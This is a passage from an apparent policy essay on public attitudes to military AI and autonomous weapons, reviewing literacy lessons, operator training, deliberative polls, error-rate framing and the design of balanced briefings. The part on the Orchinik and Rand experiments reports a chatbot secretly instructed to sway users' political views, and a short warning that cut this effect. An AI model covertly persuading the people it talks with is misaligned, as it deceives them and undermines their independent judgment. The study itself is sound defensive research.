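Correcting a voter's beliefs may be enough, because someone can feel sorry for a robot dog and still give a sensible answer about whether it should carry a gun. Feelings may matter more for a soldier who spends months beside a machine, because they could affect whether the soldier sends it into danger or questions its advice. Pollak and colleagues also warn against oversimplified corrections. Lin's list of misconceptions includes the claim that a language model is just a next-word predictor, so a campaign built on that claim would replace one mistake with another.

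### Practice with errors, and training for operators

People may learn more from watching a machine fail than from reading that it can fail. After the videos, the 604 participants in the follow-up by Chen and colleagues answered eight factual questions with help from an invented language model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. Some participants rated the mental capacities of language models before this task and others afterwards.

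Among people who watched the companion video, those who had already worked with Theta rated cognitive capacities lower than those who had not (5.41 against 5.83). The tool video group showed a similar difference. The difference was not significant across all groups combined, and the analysis was planned only as exploratory. Still, a few minutes with a flawed system seems to have reversed some of the companion video's effect.

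Participants were better at noticing contradictions than at spotting wrong answers. They agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% when it contradicted itself. People who had watched the machine video were the most suspicious of contradictions and agreed with only 57% of those answers. But participants agreed with Theta's wrong answers 80% of the time and its right ones 71% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The questions were chosen so that few people could answer them from memory.

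When targeting software marks a bus as a rocket launcher, there may be no contradiction for the operator to notice, so general wariness of AI or a habit of looking for inconsistencies would not catch the mistake. Operators would need to practise with the particular system, learn its typical errors and the conditions in which it makes them, and find out after each round whether it had been right. The members of the public who practised the aircraft task described earlier got feedback on their own performance but not on the algorithm's.

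The evidence on military training is indirect. West Point cadets followed an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but that study compared two groups and did not test a course. The experiment with Israeli military personnel, in which explanations reduced algorithm aversion, came closer to testing instruction.

An army could test a course by randomly assigning half a class of officers to take it, then giving the whole class an exercise months later with a known share of false targets. It should count the valid targets that officers reject as well as the false ones they approve. A course that showed only the software's failures might lead officers to reject everything, which is also dangerous, as the USS Vincennes case showed.

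Training of this kind makes a human check more useful. It is less likely to change what the public asks for, because voters already want a person to approve strikes and know little about how well that person can judge them.

### Deliberation

In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them briefing materials, let them discuss the subject with one another and with experts, and then repeat the survey. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a poll of this kind, with a control group, on using AI to decide where to settle refugees, how to run a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. After learning about the three cases, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in these decisions.

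Parole is the case most relevant to weapons. In Bigman and Gray's experiments, the gap between people's acceptance of a human decision-maker and of a machine was wider for parole than for a drone strike. If discussion can soften opposition to AI in parole decisions, it might also soften opposition to some military uses. But using AI in a decision can mean that software advises an official who then decides, and people already accept advisory software in war more readily than weapons that act alone.

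Support rose in the deliberative poll, while the other study found that people who know more about AI are less keen to use it. This may be partly because participants in the poll learned about particular public services, while the other study tested general knowledge and asked mostly about people's own use of AI. Participants in a deliberative poll also meet people who disagree with them, question experts and find that somebody wants their opinion, and any of these could make them more favourable. Measuring opinions before and after an event also can't show whether the changes last once people go home.

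Organisers have held several such events since then, mostly on civilian or general uses of AI. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in October 2025, and 340 others served as controls. The participants discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers, including in health care, housing and work. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the conclusions of an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 and a survey of 734 residents. In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report urging the government to set up a permanent assembly.

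DoorDash and Microsoft joined a 2026 forum on AI agents convened by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which also worked with Meta on a deliberative poll in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Arnesen, Tai and Serban note in *Deliberation and AI Optimism* that earlier deliberative polls have made people more optimistic about AI. Companies that sell AI have an interest in that result. This is a reason to publish the briefing materials, as the lab did for its poll on Colorado's law, though it doesn't make the polls biased.

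Among studies of military AI, the British focus groups run by Hadlington and colleagues come closest to deliberation. They explored what 20 people thought about AI in defence, but were not designed to test whether learning and discussion would change their views.

In *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance*, Millar and Moon make the legal argument for consulting the public about autonomous weapons in more depth. Diplomats use the term "meaningful human control" but struggle to define it. Millar and Moon argue that the public should help define it because the Martens Clause refers to the public conscience. A yes-or-no poll question is not enough for this, because people need to know what a weapon does before they can say how much human control over it is enough.

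Millar and Moon think many polls use the wrong questions, though they don't reject polling itself. They invite readers to consider whether their government should use "phased cyclotrons" to guard against terrorism. People can answer without knowing what a phased cyclotron is, because they have an opinion about terrorism. A poll on using drones against terrorist suspects has the same flaw. They suggest that one such poll, which the Washington Post reported under the headline "The American Public Loves Drones", mostly showed that Americans love eliminating terrorist suspects abroad.

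If a poll doesn't explain what a weapon is for, respondents may picture the Terminator. Millar and Moon therefore recommend describing what is distinctive about the technology and avoiding words that provoke anger or present the machine as a protector. They also want polls in more countries, because the people who would face these weapons should have a say too.

An earlier study combined a poll with a simple form of discussion. Participants read a description of a weapon, voted, and then gave a reason or backed someone else's. Many supported remotely piloted Predator drones for practical reasons, such as keeping soldiers safe. When the same people rejected autonomous Predators, they appealed to the principle that humans should always make decisions about life and death. All participants saw the questions in the same order, and only the text on piloted drones mentioned the safety of pilots,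 so some of the contrast may come from the wording. Even so, the moral objection persisted after participants had read what each weapon did.

### What researchers have tested on military questions

The table compares the main interventions, including the stated error rates from the drone experiments.

| Intervention | Subject of the test | Effect on beliefs or trust | Effect on views about policy |
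|---|---|---|---|
| Video presenting AI as a companion | Language models | People saw more mind in them | Not measured |
| Lesson in how models learn | Language models | Self-rated literacy rose, and trust fell as it did in the control group | Not measured |
| Deliberative poll | Refugees, welfare-to-work, parole | People learned about the cases | Support for AI rose |
| Explaining a system's recommendations | Replica of an Israeli targeting system | Personnel weighed the advice more carefully | Study of reliance, not policy |
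| Stating error rates | Drone strikes | Little direct evidence | Far more people chose the autonomous drone when it was safer, but nobody voted on a ban |

Only the last two interventions in the table were tested on military tasks. The deliberative poll is the only one that shows a change in support for a government policy, and it concerned civilian services. Any claim that AI literacy lessons reduce or increase opposition to autonomous weapons would be a guess.

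### When correction becomes persuasion

Someone can shift opinion on a weapon without saying anything false, by publicising only the facts that help their cause. For example, a drone might pick the wrong vehicle in 4 of 200 test runs, while human pilots do so in 9 of 200. The defence ministry could announce that the drone makes fewer than half as many mistakes as the pilots, and a campaign group could release footage of one of the drone's four failures, in which it hits a school bus.

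Messages like these probably change public support. Most people chose the autonomous drone after reading that it was less likely to hit civilians, and Kreps found that support for American drone strikes fell when the question mentioned civilian casualties. An adviser who calls only the ministry's figures "correction" is therefore favoring the ministry's side.

Correction is better defined by its aim, which is to bring people's beliefs closer to the evidence, whatever that does to their support, while persuasion aims to change their support. A ministry that is correcting beliefs would publish the drone's error rate even in years when it is high. Researchers can likewise judge a message by whether it makes people's estimates more accurate, not by how many people come to support the weapon.

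This standard is hard to apply when nobody knows the right answer, as with the error rates of autonomous weapons. In one experiment, researchers told people that such a weapon carried the same risk as a pilot. Outside the experiment, that would not be a correction, because the accurate message is that nobody has shown which is better.

People can also learn to expect one-sided arguments. In two experiments reported in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. One experiment covered housing policy, and the other covered fifteen issues from a long-running election survey. Some participants first read a short warning that AI can have motives beyond giving accurate information and may emphasise one side of an issue.

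Without the warning, opinions moved an average of about 8 points out of 100 in the chatbot's direction, and the warning cut this movement by 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI fell by less than one point, which could easily be chance, so the warning did not simply turn people against the technology. The researchers measured opinions straight after the conversation, so they don't know how long the warning's effect lasts.

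The warning that a source may be selective may also lead people to discount everything it says, including good arguments and fair corrections. The experiments had no balanced chatbot for comparison. Orchinik and Rand accept that future work should aim to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

The training game results are a small hint that this is possible. Among people who gave money to the chatbot, those who had played the game gave more than those who had not when the money was for the charity ($71.81 against $62.54), and less when there was no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). These averages leave out everyone who refused to pay, so they are weak evidence that players judged the two requests differently.

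### What balanced information would contain

A balanced briefing on an autonomous weapon would have to serve people who object to its errors, people who object on principle and people who support it. It should contain at least the following.

- A plain account of what the weapon does from launch to strike, including the points at which a person can stop it and how long that person has.
- Error rates for the weapon and for human operators under the same conditions, as numbers out of 100 strikes. They should cover attacks on the wrong people and failures to recognise real targets.
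- The number of strikes that the army expects to carry out with the weapon and without it.
- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, where they took place, and which conditions nobody has tested.
- One serious failure by a machine and one by people, such as the Patriot accidents of 2003 and the strike on children in Gaza in 2014.
- The moral arguments on both sides, which the briefing should present as arguments and not as errors for the reader to correct.
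- Which other countries have similar weapons, what a treaty would forbid, and how inspectors could tell whether a country was cheating.

A short version for the imaginary drone might read: "In the manufacturer's tests on an open range, the drone picked the wrong vehicle in 2 of every 100 runs, and pilots did so in 4 or 5. Nobody has tested the drone in a town. The army expects to launch twice as many strikes with it. Critics say that a program should not choose whom to kill, even if it makes fewer mistakes. Supporters say that refusing a more accurate weapon leads to more civilian deaths."

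The sentence about the number of strikes matters because doubling the strikes would cancel most of the drone's gain in safety. The ministry would have left that sentence out, and the campaign group would have left out the comparison with pilots.

Neither a ministry nor a campaign group should write such a briefing alone. Each could mark the sentences it disputes, and its objections could be printed beside them. Researchers could then randomly assign people to read the full briefing, only the ministry's facts, only the campaign group's facts, or nothing, and ask them about the weapon and about a treaty. They should ask again a few months later. If the full briefing changed people's estimates of error but not their views on a treaty, mistaken beliefs about accuracy would not have been driving the demand for one.
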